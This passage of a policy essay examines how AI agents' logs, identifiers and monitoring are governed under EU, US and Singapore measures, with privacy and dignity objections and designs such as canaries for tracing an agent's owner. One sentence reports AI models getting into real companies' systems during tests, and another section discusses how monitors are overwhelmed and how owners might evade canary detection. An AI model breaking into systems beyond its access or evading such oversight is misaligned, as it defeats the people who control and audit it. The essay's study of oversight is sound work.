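None of the main measures from Europe, the United States and Singapore would have required these three companies to keep matching logs:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to the wrong ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty in the EU's AI Act | Binding since August 2, 2026 | Tells people that they are dealing with AI, but does not cover messages between agents |
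| Logging duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | None, because booking flights is not a high-risk use |
| European Commission's guidelines on disclosure | Not binding | None for messages between agents |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Offers guidance on who is accountable and on technical controls |
| American work on agent identity | Drafts and consultation | The first project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources |

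Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for this requirement, the later of which is for systems built into regulated products. But Article 12 concerns each system's own log and does not require companies to use a common transaction number, so an investigator could be unable to match the records of two employers' agents even if both complied.

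The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as loss of human control. In September, after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI models had got into real companies' systems during tests, the EU maintained that its rules were sufficient. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the regulators' powers reach.

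The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, leads this work in the United States. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the same month, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. The project is meant to link agents to specific users and each action to the agent that took it.

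Much of the draft consists of questions to the public. NIST asked how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to trace its actions back to a human's authorisation, so it regarded both problems as open. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On October 27, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject.

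The project is meant to produce a practice guide, which companies could ignore. It would start with agents inside a single organisation, where they are easier to see and control. This is a sensible place to begin, but the traveller's agent comes to the broker from outside, and the broker may have no reason to trust it. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

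Singapore moved faster, launching on January 22, 2026 what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, introduce technical controls and help users act responsibly. The government updated it on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

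Private standards bodies are working on the technical details. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names eight organisations working on AI standards and finds less duplication than one might expect between two of the most important, the W3C and the IETF, which maintain standards for the web and the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda separate from the government's framework, describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. This gap matters because an identifier only helps once somebody has noticed that something went wrong.

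### Logs too long to read

Noam Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents can automatically record their work in more detail than any employee would. But they act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents.

The length of the records is mainly a problem when nobody knows yet that anything is wrong. A company can have software search for suspicious cases, but people still have to check what it finds. If the traveller complains, she can give her transaction number, and an investigator then has to read only three entries.

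Suppose that a broker's agent makes a million bookings a day, 100 of them wrong. Monitoring software flags 1 percent of all bookings and catches 90 of the wrong ones, which is an impressive rate. The staff then receive 10,000 alerts a day, of which 9,910 are false alarms. At two minutes per alert, they need

10,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 333

hours a day, or about 42 people working eight hours each. After a morning of false alarms, some of them will probably start to click the alerts away. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore such flags if they come too often.

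It would be easier to prevent this kind of mistake by having the agent ask the traveller "San Jose, California?" whenever two cities share a name. But logs are most valuable for mistakes nobody has thought of, and a check like this can't prevent those.

### A record of the user's life

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents act for people in many areas of life, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The traveller's agent read about a family wedding just to buy one ticket. Over the next year, it might also book a clinic appointment, compare loans, write to a lawyer and help her word a message to a man she no longer wants to see. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because everything an agent does passes through its deployer. Governments and deployers could abuse this for surveillance.

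Theft of the log would be a safety harm, but the objection from dignity would apply even if nobody ever stole or misused it. In 1969 the German Constitutional Court objected to compulsory cataloguing of a person's whole personality, though it allowed questions about holiday trips. A log of one flight is much like those questions, but a compulsory, complete log of an agent that handles most of someone's affairs is much closer to such a catalogue.

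*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) compares constant digital recording to the panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch any inmate but inmates cannot tell when they are being watched. People who are constantly recorded are visible to institutions whose methods and purposes they cannot see. The paper argues that this undermines their autonomy and their status as co-authors of the social order, and so their dignity. On the relational view, this imbalance is a large part of the wrong, because a person cannot object to a judgment somebody forms from her log if she never learns about it.

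Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues also regard personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person", and hold that some uses remain wrong even with the person's nominal consent. The first claim seems too strong for a flight booking, which is as much about the airline's business as about the passenger. The second is more convincing, because a traveller who ticks a box to accept full logging has not chosen very freely if every agent requires it and booking without one has become slow and expensive.

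Dignity is a reason to keep logs as well as a reason to limit them. Without logs, the traveller who lands in California cannot find out what happened and has little chance of holding the broker to account. Kate Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation applies to her as much as to a rejected borrower.

The law could reduce the conflict by requiring detailed logs from companies and leaving the traveller's own log under her control. The broker and the airline have no private lives to protect, and their agents' logs would explain most of what she needs to know. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that visibility into business uses of agents may matter more than visibility into personal ones. Some of the conflict would remain, because the broker's log also contains the traveller's messages.

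### Designs that limit what a log reveals

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' identities and reveal them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The broker's log would then contain a code instead of a name, and a court could ask the intermediary whose code it was. This would protect someone who only asks about prices more than it would protect a passenger, whose name the airline needs anyway. The intermediary's database would also be an attractive target for thieves.

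Chan and colleagues also propose limits on what each investigator can see. An investigator might get only statistics, records without names, or records with names. Access might cover all of the data, only the results of approved searches, or only single records for which there is a compelling reason. An investigator tracing the wrong ticket needs three records with names, while a regulator who wants to know how often agents confuse cities needs only statistics. The regulator could use differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the totals so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's record was included.

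Removing names from records gives people only limited protection. Anyone who knows that a woman flew to a wedding on May 14 might still identify her record. The German court's objection also applied to anonymous data, so recording less may be more important than making records anonymous.

Companies can also delete logs early, but people often discover mistakes late. The 2024 paper mentions a Google service whose "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. With that option, a traveller who booked in March and noticed a mistake in May would find no log of the booking. A broker could instead keep each booking's log until a month after the flight. This would not work for harms that may take years to show, such as a hiring agent's bias.

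Another option is for the broker to delete the message after the flight and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The traveller would keep the message on her own device. In a dispute she could produce it, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. She would decide whether to reveal it, so she could withhold it if it showed that her own agent was to blame.

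*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to find an agent's owner without registering every agent in advance or making agents constantly identify themselves. Investigators place a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its own systems for the canary. Canaries based on particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. For owners who try to evade it, the paper proposes canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing and can't be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task.

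This method exposes far less about ordinary users than a permanent identifier does. But it can only reveal whose agent is causing trouble, not how three agents came to buy the wrong ticket. The vendor presumably also has to keep some record of what its agents read, at least long enough to search it. The method would not find an agent that someone runs on their own computer without a vendor.

### Control over identifiers

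Agents on private computers may also lack identifiers, because they have no deployer to attach one. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and other services could refuse agents without an identifier. An agent might avoid refusal by posing as a human, but many users would prefer to use an identifier because it is more convenient.

Such refusals would give a lot of power to whoever issues the identifiers. If airlines accepted only agents from a few approved deployers, the traveller would have to use one of those agents, even if it logged far more than necessary or worked badly in her language. Asking the companies that rent out computing power to watch for unidentified agents would raise a similar concern. A few companies dominate that market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

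Identifiers can also protect big companies from competition. Chan and colleagues fear that agents' identifiers and reputations might be useless outside the system that issued them, just as a restaurant cannot take its Yelp reviews to Google. A bad standard may also be hard to replace. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks lets any network claim to have a route to another without proving it. Because of this flaw, a Pakistani provider that was trying to block YouTube within Pakistan in 2008 accidentally took it down worldwide. A version of the protocol that checks these claims exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

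The 2024 paper offers several remedies. A non-profit organisation could issue identifiers free of charge, as Let's Encrypt does with the certificates that secure websites. Only high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, might require identifiers. The law could also reduce the liability of users who follow a voluntary standard, rather than shut out those who don't.

Free identifiers would make it easier to enter the market, but someone could still revoke them. Revocation is useful against an agent that runs scams, but it becomes dangerous if people need an agent to book travel, deal with a bank or apply for benefits, because a mistake could cut someone off from all three. That person would need to learn the reason and have someone to appeal to, like the loan applicant with 58 points.
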